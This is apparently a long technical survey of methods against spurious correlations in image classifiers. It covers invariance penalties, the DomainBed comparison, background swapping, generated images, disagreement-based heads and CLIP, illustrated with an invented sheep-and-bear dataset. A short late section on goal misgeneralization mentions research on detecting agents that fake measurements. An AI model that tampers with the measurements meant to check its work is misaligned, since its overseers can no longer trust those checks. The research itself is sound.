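This happens because IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the scores together would reduce the loss. In the solution it finds, the scores are slightly too high when shape and colour agree and slightly too low when they disagree. These errors cancel exactly in both environments, so the penalty is zero even though the network uses colour. Adding more environments does not reveal the problem, because the errors cancel there too.

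All three predictors still give every picture the label its shape suggests and differ only in confidence, so the example shows a flaw in the penalty more than a serious practical problem. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these percentages, IRMv1 and standard training did about equally well. On the original percentages IRMv1 did much better, but choosing its settings on the training environments would have selected a network that did worse than one that always outputs zero.

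Small samples also cause trouble. In a finite collection, shape might by chance be right 75.5% of the time in one environment and 74.5% in another. No useful predictor is then exactly invariant, so a very strong penalty pushes the network towards giving every picture a score of zero.

### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran the broadest test of these methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Domain generalisation is the usual name for training on several environments to do well in a new one. They used their software, DomainBed, to compare standard training with eight other methods on seven datasets, including the coloured digits, the camera-trap photographs and several collections that mix photographs with drawings. They held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks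 in total.

They also compared choosing the settings on pictures from the training environments with choosing them on pictures from the held-out environment itself. The table shows accuracy in the held-out environment for each method.

| Settings chosen on | Method | Coloured digits | Camera traps | Average, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | Standard training | 52.0% | 47.2% | 67.0% |
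| Training environments | IRM | 51.8% | 47.9% | 66.0% |
| Held-out environment | Standard training | 58.5% | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Held-out environment | IRM | 70.2% | 50.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat standard training's average by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. IRM did much better than standard training on the coloured digits, but only when the settings were chosen on the held-out environment. Its overall average was one point lower than standard training's, mostly because of one dataset, DomainNet. REx did no better on the four datasets where its developers tested it with settings chosen on the training environments. It scored 52.1% on the coloured digits and was within a point of standard training on the other three.

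The coloured-digits column averages accuracy over three held-out environments, only one of which has the colour reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that existing methods kept high accuracy in the other two but did poorly in the reversed one, so an average near 50% hides a severe failure in that environment.

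Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strong performance of standard training to a larger network, heavy augmentation and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that competing methods might benefit from the same improvements.

### Was it a fair test?

Defenders of invariance can reply that most of DomainBed contains few spurious correlations for these methods to remove. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a dataset of deliberate spurious correlations, observes that apart from the coloured digits, the DomainBed collections were not designed around them. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) similarly notes that in collections of this type, a drawing style does not go with a particular class the way water goes with waterbirds. If dogs and horses both appear as sketches and as photographs, the style does not help a classifier tell them apart.

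The reply is fair, so DomainBed is weak evidence about a collection where 95% of sheep are white. The reply is less convincing for the camera traps, where each camera's background is fixed and the mix of species differs from camera to camera. IRM had no clear advantage there with either method of choosing settings.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added strong spurious correlations to medical data and found that these methods beat standard training significantly only when the correlation was extreme. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained on data without the correlation.

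Wrong labels may explain part of the difference between results on artificial and real tests. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) shows that label noise makes standard training rely more on spurious cues, and that methods such as IRM are less affected in artificial data. On real datasets, this advantage did not reliably produce higher accuracy. Qiao and Low conjecture that spurious correlations harm standard training less in practice than in constructed examples. The coloured digits, with a quarter of their labels wrong, would then be an unusually favourable test for IRM.

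### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

No one has shown that an invariance penalty such as IRM or REx reliably beats well-tuned standard training on natural photographs. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still starts from the DomainBed result. Teterwak and colleagues (2025) found that a better-tuned version of standard training outperformed all the recent methods on DomainBed, according to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

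Rankings also change when researchers repeat the experiments. CORAL, an older method that matches the mean and covariance of the representation across environments, had a published score of 47.6% on the camera traps, against 46.1% for standard training. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports its own runs of both methods, in which CORAL scored 41.6% and standard training 49.0%.

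Some other kinds of methods do report gains. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) trains a network to give similar representations to pictures of the same class from different environments. The network reached 53.7% on the camera traps, compared with 47.8% for standard training. The choice of baseline alone can't explain that lead, since the highest of these scores for standard training is 49.0%.

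Better pretraining tends to reduce such gains. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that with strong pretrained networks, several leading methods often did barely better than simply training a new last layer, or did worse. Its own text-guided method kept a clear lead on every network tested. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the standard collections are too easy for large models, possibly because those models saw the pictures during pretraining.

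Zhu and colleagues suggest that standard training is hard to beat because, in most photograph collections, one classifier can be the best in every environment. A clearly visible sheep, for example, should be labelled a sheep wherever it was photographed. In principle, training on all the photographs together is then enough, given sufficient data. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected something similar for pictures that people label by looking at them.

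Zhu and colleagues prove that ignoring the place lowers accuracy when the best answer depends on it, and they propose giving the classifier a description of the place. IRM does the opposite by discarding whatever varies between places. Knowing that the photograph came from sea ice could be enough to identify the half-hidden white bear.

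## Can edited or generated images break the link?

A developer who cannot photograph sheep in more places can edit the backgrounds of existing photographs. If the same sheep appears on grass, sand and snow, always with the label "sheep", the background no longer predicts the label.

Suppose that 90% of the sheep and 10% of the bears in a training set stand on grass. Grass then has log-odds of ln 9 = 2.20 in favour of "sheep". If a program pastes every animal onto a random background, taken half the time from a sheep photograph and otherwise from a bear photograph, half the animals of each species end up on grass and the log-odds fall to zero. This removes the link completely only if the edited pictures replace the originals. If training uses each original alongside one edited copy, 70% of the sheep and 30% of the bears stand on grass, and the log-odds are still ln(7/3) = 0.85.

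### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automated the procedure under the name AutoBackSwap:

1. **Find the object.** A small network divides each photograph into 16 by 16 patches and estimates whether each patch shows the animal. To train it for Waterbirds, one person marked the patches in 287 photographs, which took a little over four hours.
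2. **Cut it out.** The program applies two thresholds. The cut-out keeps only patches that almost certainly show the animal, while the background loses every patch that might.
3. **Fill the hole.** An image generator paints over the gap in the background.
4. **Recombine.** The program rotates, resizes and shifts the cut-out, picks a class at random, and pastes the cut-out onto a background from that class.
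5. **Train.** The new picture keeps the animal's label, and standard training does the rest.

The method needs no cue labels, because the class of the photograph that supplied a background predicts well enough whether the background shows land or water. The table gives worst-group accuracy. For the middle column, the researchers removed all 240 exceptions from the Waterbirds training set.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, no exceptions | Spurious Vehicles |
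|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 9.5% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 4.8% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| Earlier editing method with exact outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | 92.2% | 87.2% |

Roder and Schweighofer created Spurious Vehicles, a set of artificial pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. In the training images, two of the vehicle classes appear only in two of the scenes, and the other two classes appear only in the other two scenes. The test images swap these pairings. Group DRO can change how much each group counts in training, but no group in this training set breaks the link between vehicle and scene. Guessing would score 25%, so a worst-group score of 4.8% suggests that the network was relying on the scene.

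The results were less even on Spawrious, a dataset of generated dog pictures. AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 92.6% across the test's six versions. It raised the score from 34.5% to 72.5% on one version but did no better than standard training on the easiest version with a shared background.

Errors in separating the object from its surroundings limit the gain. On Spurious Vehicles, worst-group accuracy rose from 87.2% to 90.1% when the researchers replaced the small network's patches with reference outlines. That difference is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, but experiments on Waterbirds support the same conclusion. Accuracy there fell sharply when the 287 training examples marked a patch as "bird" only if the bird filled it completely, but fell only slightly when a single pixel of bird was enough. The strict rule probably left pieces of the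 original bird in the background, so they appeared behind a bird of the other class. The method used to fill the hole mattered much less. The image generator scored only about 2 points more than simple substitutes such as painting the hole in the picture's average colour.

### Generating new backgrounds

Swapping can only reuse scenery already in the collection. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) instead uses a diffusion model to paint new scenery around each object. One program finds the object from its class name, another traces its outline, and the diffusion model repaints everything outside the outline to match a written description. For Waterbirds, the four descriptions were an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain and a forest. With the originals included, about 59% of the landbird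 pictures and 41% of the waterbird pictures then show land, compared with 95% and 5% before.

The researchers did not rely on the extra pictures alone. Before the network saw any class labels, they trained it to give similar representations to two pictures of the same object on different backgrounds. For each picture, the loss is

−ln( e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) ),

where s₊ is its similarity to the other picture of the same object, the sum covers its similarity s to every other picture in the batch, and τ is 0.2. Suppose a sheep on grass has a similarity of 0.6 to the same sheep on snow and 0.8 to a bear on grass. With only these two pictures for comparison, the loss is 1.31. If the two similarities were the other way round, it would be 0.31, so training pushes the network to compare animals instead of scenery. Finally, the network trains on class labels, with two passes in which all groups count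 equally and four with Group DRO.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The lead over DFR on Waterbirds and NICO++ is too small to be meaningful, especially on NICO++, where the new method's scores varied by 3.8 points between runs. MetaShift gives better evidence because its training photographs show cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bicycles, while its test photographs show both animals with shelves. NICO++ mainly tests how well the network tells foxes from wolves in unfamiliar autumn and dimly lit scenes, since both animals appear in all four training settings.

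On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 89.6% without the comparison of backgrounds and to 85.8% when every layer trained at the same speed. Part of the result therefore comes from careful tuning of the final stage. That stage also uses cue labels, which AutoBackSwap does not need.

### New shortcuts from the editing itself

Generated images can introduce a new cue. Suppose a developer balances the invented flock by generating 900 dark sheep and 900 white bears.

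| | Sheep | Bears |
|---|---|---|
| Real, white | 950 | 50 |
| Real, dark | 50 | 950 |
| Generated, white | 0 | 900 |
| Generated, dark | 900 | 0 |

Fur colour alone no longer predicts the species. But if the network can distinguish generated pictures from real ones, it can apply the fur rule to real pictures and the reverse rule to generated ones. It would then classify 3,700 of the 3,800 training pictures (97%) correctly but still mislabel every real dark sheep.

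Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that choosing the added pictures more carefully cannot remove this shortcut. The real photographs keep their original correlation whatever is added, so the cue and the source of a picture (real or generated) together always carry some information about the label. They propose training the network first on a balanced set of generated pictures and then on the real photographs, so training never mixes the two. They tested this method on SpuCo Animals, a dataset of birds and dogs with misleading backgrounds. Averaged over several strengths of correlation, worst-group accuracy was 30.6% with no generated pictures, 59.5% when generated pictures filled up the rare groups, and 72.6% with the two-stage method. Mixing real and generated pictures therefore helped a good deal, despite the new shortcut.

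AutoBackSwap reduces this problem differently, by training only on composites, including some that show the animal on its usual kind of background, so the marks of pasting do not point to either class. The network may still come to expect such marks. Testing on Waterbirds cannot reveal this weakness, because its test images are composites too. Yadav and colleagues tested on unedited photographs in MetaShift and NICO++. To make their training pictures look more natural, they pasted the original object back over the generated picture with a blurred edge, and discarded pictures in which a program could no longer find the object.

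The generator also has its own biases. A prompt for "a sheep on a beach" may produce a white sheep, because most sheep in the generator's training pictures were white. Qraitem and colleagues warn of these hidden biases and note that image generators sometimes fail to follow prompts that combine several things. To measure the possible harm, they generated pictures of smiling and unsmiling faces with the same skew as the real data. Worst-group accuracy was 69.6% after training on these pictures first, compared with 82.3% when the generated set was balanced.

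### Recombining and masking parts of a picture

A developer without object outlines can use the network's own heatmaps to divide up a photograph. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) starts with photographs that a trained network labels correctly and confidently. It hides more and more of each photograph, beginning with the pixels that have the lowest heatmap scores, and tracks the loss. The loss stays low until the masking reaches something the network relies on, then climbs steeply. The method keeps the part still visible just before the climb, pastes it onto the masked-out part of a photograph from another class, and fills any gaps with the average colour. It then retrains the network's last layer on these combined images.

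The part of an image that the network relies on may be the animal or the shortcut. For Waterbirds, the heatmaps highlighted the birds more than the scenery. For pictures that paired a handwritten digit with a car or truck, they highlighted the digit, the spurious cue, more than the vehicle. The researchers therefore try both assumptions and keep the one with the higher worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This step requires cue labels for that set. The method reached 92.3% on Waterbirds and 78.3% on MetaShift.

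*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) skips this choice. It hides whatever the trained network relied on most, then trains the network for one more pass on the masked photographs so that it has to find other cues. A network that relied on the grass now has to use the sheep, but if it already relied on the sheep, the mask hides the sheep and leaves the grass. In the comparison by Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues, MaskTune scored 86.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for standard training. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, it scored 65.8%, compared with 72.8% for standard training.

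A program can also mask the background when the network makes its prediction. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) includes an image of a jaybird on a beach that the paper's unmasked network labelled "sea lion" and its masked network labelled correctly. The researchers chose such examples to illustrate the effect.

Masking a cue deep inside the network is less reliable than masking its pixels. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) run a network on a picture with the cue and on a copy without it. They then replace the numbers at the cue's position with those from the copy, one layer at a time. If the cue had raised a label's score by 4 points and the replacement lowers it by 3.6, it has undone 90% of the effect. They found that this share stays high in the early layers and then drops sharply, because by then the cue's influence has spread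 to other positions. Blanking out a grass background in a late layer may therefore leave its effect on the label almost intact.

### Why fur is harder to edit

All these methods require the spurious cue and the animal to be in different parts of the image. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues designed their method only for spurious parts of a picture, such as the scenery, and not for spurious attributes of the object itself, such as the colour of a digit. It did worse than DFR on CelebA, at 81.9% compared with 88.3%. They point out that the volume of the hair in these portraits also correlates with its colour, and no mask can separate the two.

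Roder and Schweighofer likewise state that background swapping does not address texture bias or cues on the object itself. A white sheep stays white on every background. The training used by Yadav and colleagues could strengthen the network's reliance on fur colour, because the white coat in two pictures of the same sheep helps the network match them.

A program can use an outline of the animal to recolour it, but the label may then be wrong. A black sheep is still a sheep, but if the classes include "polar bear" and "brown bear", it is unclear which label fits a polar bear with brown fur. Changing the texture raises the same problem, since the curl of a fleece helps identify a sheep. Repainting everything, as in Stylized-ImageNet, avoids this problem but also discards texture that the network could have used legitimately.

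Someone therefore has to decide what may vary. For MetaShift, Yadav and colleagues gave the image generator descriptions that included a bed, a sofa, a bench and a bicycle, which were the spurious cues. A developer who did not know about those objects would have had to guess them. Varying the background also discards useful context. Roder and Schweighofer add that pictures of objects in places where they could not be might cause unexpected errors in safety-critical uses.

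### Training on counterfactual pictures

Instead of naming the cue, a developer can let a trained classifier determine the edit. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, search for a slightly altered picture x′ that the classifier assigns to a chosen label ỹ. They minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + γL(x′, ỹ) − τq(x′, ỹ) + β‖x′ − x‖₀.

- The first term keeps x′ close to the original picture x.
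- L is the classifier's loss for the label ỹ, so it falls as the classifier accepts that label.
- q estimates how typical x′ is of pictures with that label, which is meant to keep the alteration plausible.
- The last term counts the altered values, so it favours changing few of them.
- γ, τ and β set the balance between these aims.

A new network is then trained on the altered pictures with the label ỹ, even though it is wrong for the animal shown. This works because ỹ is chosen at random, so the original bird and its background carry no information about it. The network can learn only from the alterations, which contain features of the chosen class.

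On unaltered Waterbirds photographs, the new network scored 76.1% on the worst group, compared with 65.0% for standard training. Networks trained on alterations without the plausibility term scored between 56.6% and 63.0%. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with standard training after careful tuning, which makes the new network's gain less impressive. The method also does not guarantee that the alterations are to the bird, because a classifier that relies on water may change its prediction when the water changes.

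### Removing photographs instead of adding them

Deleting photographs can also weaken a cue, even one that isn't confined to one part of the image. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that networks learn a spurious cue mainly from the pictures in which the object is hardest to recognise. They drew a line across 100 pictures, or 2%, of one CIFAR-10 class. The network learned to ignore the line when they chose the easiest pictures, but when they chose the hardest, it gave that class's label to nearly every test picture of another class that had the same line.

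This fits the geometric skew account, in which the least clear white sheep make fur useful as a cue. Discarding them should reduce the network's reliance on fur. Mulchandani and Kim tested the idea on portraits in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, so glasses became a cue for "male". Accuracy on women with glasses improved greatly when they removed the hardest tenth of the men with glasses, but not when they removed the easiest 97% of these men.

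When a cue is this rare, a developer can discard the hardest photographs in each class without knowing what the cue is. Doing this with a common cue would make the problem worse, because the hardest photographs are then mostly the exceptions. Mulchandani and Kim therefore use cue labels on Waterbirds and remove hard photographs only from the groups where the background matches the bird. This gave 90.9% accuracy on the worst group, though they also made the two classes equal in size, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

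*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* uses two measures of difficulty instead of cue labels. As in Learning from Failure, the method first trains a deliberately biased network, whose losses reflect the background. A second network learns only what the first has not explained, so its losses reflect the bird. The method keeps photographs on which the first network has high losses, then fills the remaining places with other photographs, using the second network's losses to include birds of varying difficulty.

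Standard training on a selected 10% of the Waterbirds training photographs reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 62.2% for a random 10%. A tenth is about 480 photographs, so a perfect selection could include all 240 photographs whose background doesn't match the bird, and these would make up half the total. A random tenth balanced using cue labels reached 92.7%, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from balancing the groups.

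## What if every sheep in the training set is white?

Without its 50 dark sheep and 50 white bears, the invented dataset contains 950 white sheep and 950 dark bears. If every animal's shape is clear, the fur rule and the shape rule both label all 1,900 photographs correctly, and both would score 100% on a random test split, so no one can tell from the labels which rule the developer intended. Because of simplicity bias, a network will probably learn whichever cue is easier.

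Most remedies for spurious cues need training images that break the pattern, such as dark sheep. Without any, reweighting would have to give dark sheep a weight of 500/0, which is undefined, and Group DRO has no dark-sheep group to favour. Just Train Twice (JTT) has no misclassified images to copy, because the fur rule classifies every training image correctly. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete correlation, where the minority groups are absent from training, as the harder setting.

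### Training classifiers to disagree

A developer can keep both rules and postpone the choice. This takes a second collection of photographs, without labels, in which the cues sometimes separate. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis that gives one network two last layers, or heads, on a shared representation. Both heads learn to label the training photographs correctly, while their answers on the unlabelled photographs should be statistically independent. The loss is

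L₁ + L₂ + λ₁ I(ŷ₁; ŷ₂) + λ₂ [D(p(ŷ₁) ‖ p(y)) + D(p(ŷ₂) ‖ p(y))].

- L₁ and L₂ are the heads' ordinary losses on the training photographs.
- I is the information that the heads' answers ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ share on the unlabelled photographs.
- D measures how far each head's mix of answers departs from an expected mix p(y), such as half sheep and half bears. This stops a head from calling every new animal a sheep.
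- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

Suppose the unlabelled collection has 50 white sheep, 50 dark sheep, 50 white bears and 50 dark bears. If both heads use fur, they always agree, and their mutual information, I, is ln 2, or 0.69. If one uses fur and the other shape, each of the four combinations of answers occurs a quarter of the time, and I is zero. If one used fur and the other reversed the fur rule on the new photographs, they would always disagree, but I would again be 0.69, because each head's answer would still determine the other's. Lee and colleagues therefore chose independence over maximum disagreement.

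D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Agree to Disagree*, does seek maximum disagreement. It trains one network in the standard way, then trains a second with its ordinary loss plus α times the average of this penalty over the unlabelled photographs:

−ln[ p₁(sheep) p₂(bear) + p₁(bear) p₂(sheep) ].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. If both networks give a white bear a 95% chance of being a sheep, the penalty is 2.35. If the second instead gives it a 95% chance of being a bear, the penalty falls to 0.10. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a result for two binary cues that predict the label equally well. If the first network uses only one cue and the unlabelled examples combine the cues in new ways, the second network will use only the other cue. They train the networks one after the other because training both at once was unstable.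 *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* does the same for a similar reason.

### One white bear on ice

Once the heads differ, a few labels can decide between them. DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by how far apart the heads' probabilities are, and a person labels those at the top. Suppose the heads give these chances of "sheep":

| Unlabelled photograph | Fur head | Shape head | Difference |
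|---|---|---|---|
| White bear on ice | 98% | 5% | 93 points |
| White bear half hidden behind a rock | 98% | 40% | 58 points |
| White sheep on grass | 98% | 96% | 2 points |

The developer labels the first photograph "bear". The fur head is wrong and the shape head is right, so the developer keeps the shape head. Labeling the white sheep would not have helped the developer choose, since both heads classify it correctly. In an experiment with pictures that paired a handwritten digit with a car or truck, Lee and colleagues found that one label chosen this way was enough to pick the better head.

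Labelling randomly chosen photographs takes more work. Lee and colleagues prove that, with N heads, 2 ln(2N/δ)/Δ² such labels are enough to pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. If the fur head is wrong on 50% of the new photographs and the shape head on 10%, the formula shows that 55 labels are enough for 95% certainty. In practice, 32 labels were enough for the digits and vehicles.

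One label can decide only between the rules that the heads have learned. Suppose all the training photographs show grass and all the unlabelled ones show ice. A second head could follow the fur rule on grass and reverse it on ice, without learning anything about shape. It would label the white bear on ice correctly and win the comparison, but then call a white sheep on ice "bear". Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two collections apart is easier than learning a second cue. The developer should therefore also label a white sheep on ice, although a ranking by disagreement might not put it near the top if no head has learned shape.

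Lee and colleagues also suggest using heatmaps to choose a head, which requires no new labels. For the digits and vehicles, one head's heatmap covered the digit and the other's covered the vehicle. Fur and outline overlap, so a heatmap would be less helpful for the sheep.

### Results without exceptions

Lee and colleagues removed the minority groups from several standard training sets. The table shows worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA portraits in which lipstick was the cue for an open mouth, and MultiNLI sentence pairs.

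| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Standard training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

The comparison is uneven, because DivDis also had unlabelled photographs from the new setting and 16 labels. Last-layer retraining is a fairer comparison, because it can use such labels too. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 labels did better than last-layer retraining with 128. Training two ordinary networks and choosing the better one gave only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so most of the gain comes from making the heads differ. However, on portraits in which high cheekbones were the cue for wavy hair, DivDis scored 67.1%, below Group DRO at 83.7% and even standard training at 71.9%.

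D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on digits whose colour always matched the label in training, and from 50.0% to 73.3% on the digits and vehicles. For those results, D-BAT used unlabelled pictures of the same kind as the test pictures. When the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks, accuracy on the digits and vehicles was only 58.0%.

Datasets with more than two cues are harder. Lee and colleagues combined four small pictures into one: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object from CIFAR-10. Any one of the four was enough to determine the label. With four heads, the best head for each part scored 99.4% on the digit, 75.1% on the house number, 66.1% on the clothing and 53.4% on the object. The object score is close to guessing, although the upper bound for that part was 68.7%.

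Evidence from real medical images is mixed. Chest X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the drain that doctors use to treat it. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised a standard measure of ranking quality, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, only from 0.717 to 0.737. On tissue slides from a new hospital, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1%. Neither dataset has a known cue that matches the label perfectly, so these results provide little evidence about a training set in which every sheep is white.

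### The mix of unlabelled photographs

Lee and colleagues used the balanced Waterbirds validation set as their unlabelled collection, so the correct bird and background labels were independent, as the DivDis loss requires. In a developer's own photographs, the corresponding labels may not be independent.

Suppose only 10% of the new animals are exceptions, with equal numbers of sheep and bears. A perfect fur head and a perfect shape head would agree on 90% of the photographs, and their shared information would be 0.37 instead of zero. The DivDis penalty would then push at least one head away from its correct rule. D-BAT has the same problem whenever the unlabelled collection includes white sheep or dark bears, because it rewards disagreement on those animals too.

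In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the spurious cue was right in the unlabelled pictures of the digits and vehicles. DivDis worked best when the cue was right for half the pictures, and D-BAT worked best when it was always wrong. At other proportions, accuracy fell by as much as 30 points. Changing the strength of the penalty or adding classifiers did not restore the lost accuracy.

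Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little. For any set of new photographs with two possible labels, it is possible to construct nearly twice as many classifiers as there are photographs, with no two agreeing on more than half the photographs and none doing better than guessing. DivDis and D-BAT therefore depend on the network's tendency to learn meaningful cues, much as methods that search unlabelled data for groups depend on some assumption about the cue. In experiments on fully correlated Waterbirds and a collection of household objects, replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. When DivDis used its second-best network, increasing the number of heads from two to five changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 49.4% to 48.4%.

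*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed target with a minimum. The developer estimates that the rules disagree on at least some share of the new photographs, such as 10%. ACE finds the photographs on which its two heads are already most likely to disagree, up to that share, and trains the heads to disagree on them more confidently. It doesn't train them to disagree on the rest, so they can still agree about white sheep.

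Across six fully correlated datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% recovered both cues best when the true rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above but poorly below that. The developer therefore still has to guess the true rate. Daniels and colleagues propose trying several minimums and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably raise the loss on held-out photographs, but they used the test results to decide what counted as noticeable.

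### Using the meaning of the label

The class names contain information that the training labels lack. Suppose every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. If the developer renamed the classes "water" and "land", standard training would produce the same network, but the background would now be the core cue. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this thought experiment to argue that the meaning of the task determines which cues are spurious. Knowing that both classes are kinds of bird is enough to rule out the background.

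Their method, SupER, gets this knowledge from CLIP, the image-and-text model. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. CLIP compares each photograph with a phrase such as "a bird", which yields a heatmap M of the relevant regions.
2. A second network compresses the photograph into a representation with two parts. It also learns to rebuild the photograph from them, under a penalty that encourages the numbers in the representation to vary independently.
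3. Each part has its own last layer, which predicts the label and has its own heatmap, H₁ or H₂. Training reduces ‖M − H₁‖² + ‖(1 − M) − H₂‖², so the first part should cover the bird and the second everything else.
4. A penalty on large weights in the first last layer encourages it to use many features of the bird instead of one. Only this layer classifies new photographs.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, 95% matching | Waterbirds, 100% matching |
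|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| JTT | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |

SupER does no better than the older methods when the training set contains exceptions, but it loses only about 5 points when there are none. A network trained and tested on birds with the background removed scored 83.0% in the fully correlated version, so SupER recovered most of the possible gain. SupER needs no cue labels on the training photographs, but the researchers used cue labels on the validation set to decide when to stop training each method.

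Standard training scored 46.4% here but 7.0% in the comparison by Lee and colleagues. Because the baselines differ so much between experiments, we can't tell from SupER's 79.7% and DivDis's 82.4% which method is better. Roder and Schweighofer's background swapping, which reached 92.2% with no exceptions in the training set, also relies on outside knowledge, because a person first has to mark the bird in some photographs.

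The broader class has to be specific. On Spawrious, a collection of generated dog pictures, changing the phrase from "dog" to "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points on average. More seriously, the SupER paper acknowledges that the method may do worse when the spurious cue lies within the broader class. White fur is part of the animal, so a heatmap for "animal" would include it, and the penalty on large weights would encourage the network to use fur alongside shape. When every sheep in the training set is white, a method needs the additional fact that sheep can be black, and SupER has no way to use it.

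### Learning an unintended goal

Some AI safety researchers study the same ambiguity in systems that act. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a system that remains capable in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. It treats spurious correlations in image classification as a case of this. For example, a classifier that relies on snow can be seen as having learned the goal of detecting snow.

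Daniels and colleagues use "concept extrapolation" to mean carrying an intended concept over to new, unlabelled data, and ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied an ACE agent to a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so an agent may learn to run right instead of seeking the coin. They report that the ACE agent solved this challenge without new reward information in the changed levels.

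Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on language models that had to detect tampering with measurements. In the trusted training examples, good measurements always meant a good outcome, while in the other examples an agent might have faked the measurements. ACE did better than the simple baselines, but a method that looks for disagreement among several measurements did best. ACE does not use such disagreement, so it might still help if an agent's tampering left the measurements consistent.

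## Do models trained on web images and text avoid the problem?

The web has pictures of sheep in many colours and places, often with captions that mention what is unusual about them. A model trained on these pictures and captions might therefore depend less on white fur and grass than one trained only on white sheep, which has no evidence that sheep can be black. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is the best-known model trained on web images and text.

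### How CLIP labels a photograph

CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a representation, and the other turns a piece of text into a representation of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pictures with captions. Training makes each picture's representation similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of the other captions in the batch, and does the same for each caption in reverse. There is no fixed list of labels. To classify a photograph, a developer takes four steps:

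1. Insert each class name into a template, such as "a photo of a sheep". The filled-in template is called a prompt.
2. Compute a text representation uᵢ for each prompt.
3. Compute the photograph's representation v.
4. Choose the class with the highest cosine similarity, v · uᵢ / (‖v‖ ‖uᵢ‖), which ranges from −1 to 1.

Spurious cues can still enter zero-shot classification through the captions used in training. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE* that a caption such as "a photo of a landbird" usually leaves out the land behind the bird. If most pictures with that caption show land, the model can learn to associate the caption with the land as well as the bird.

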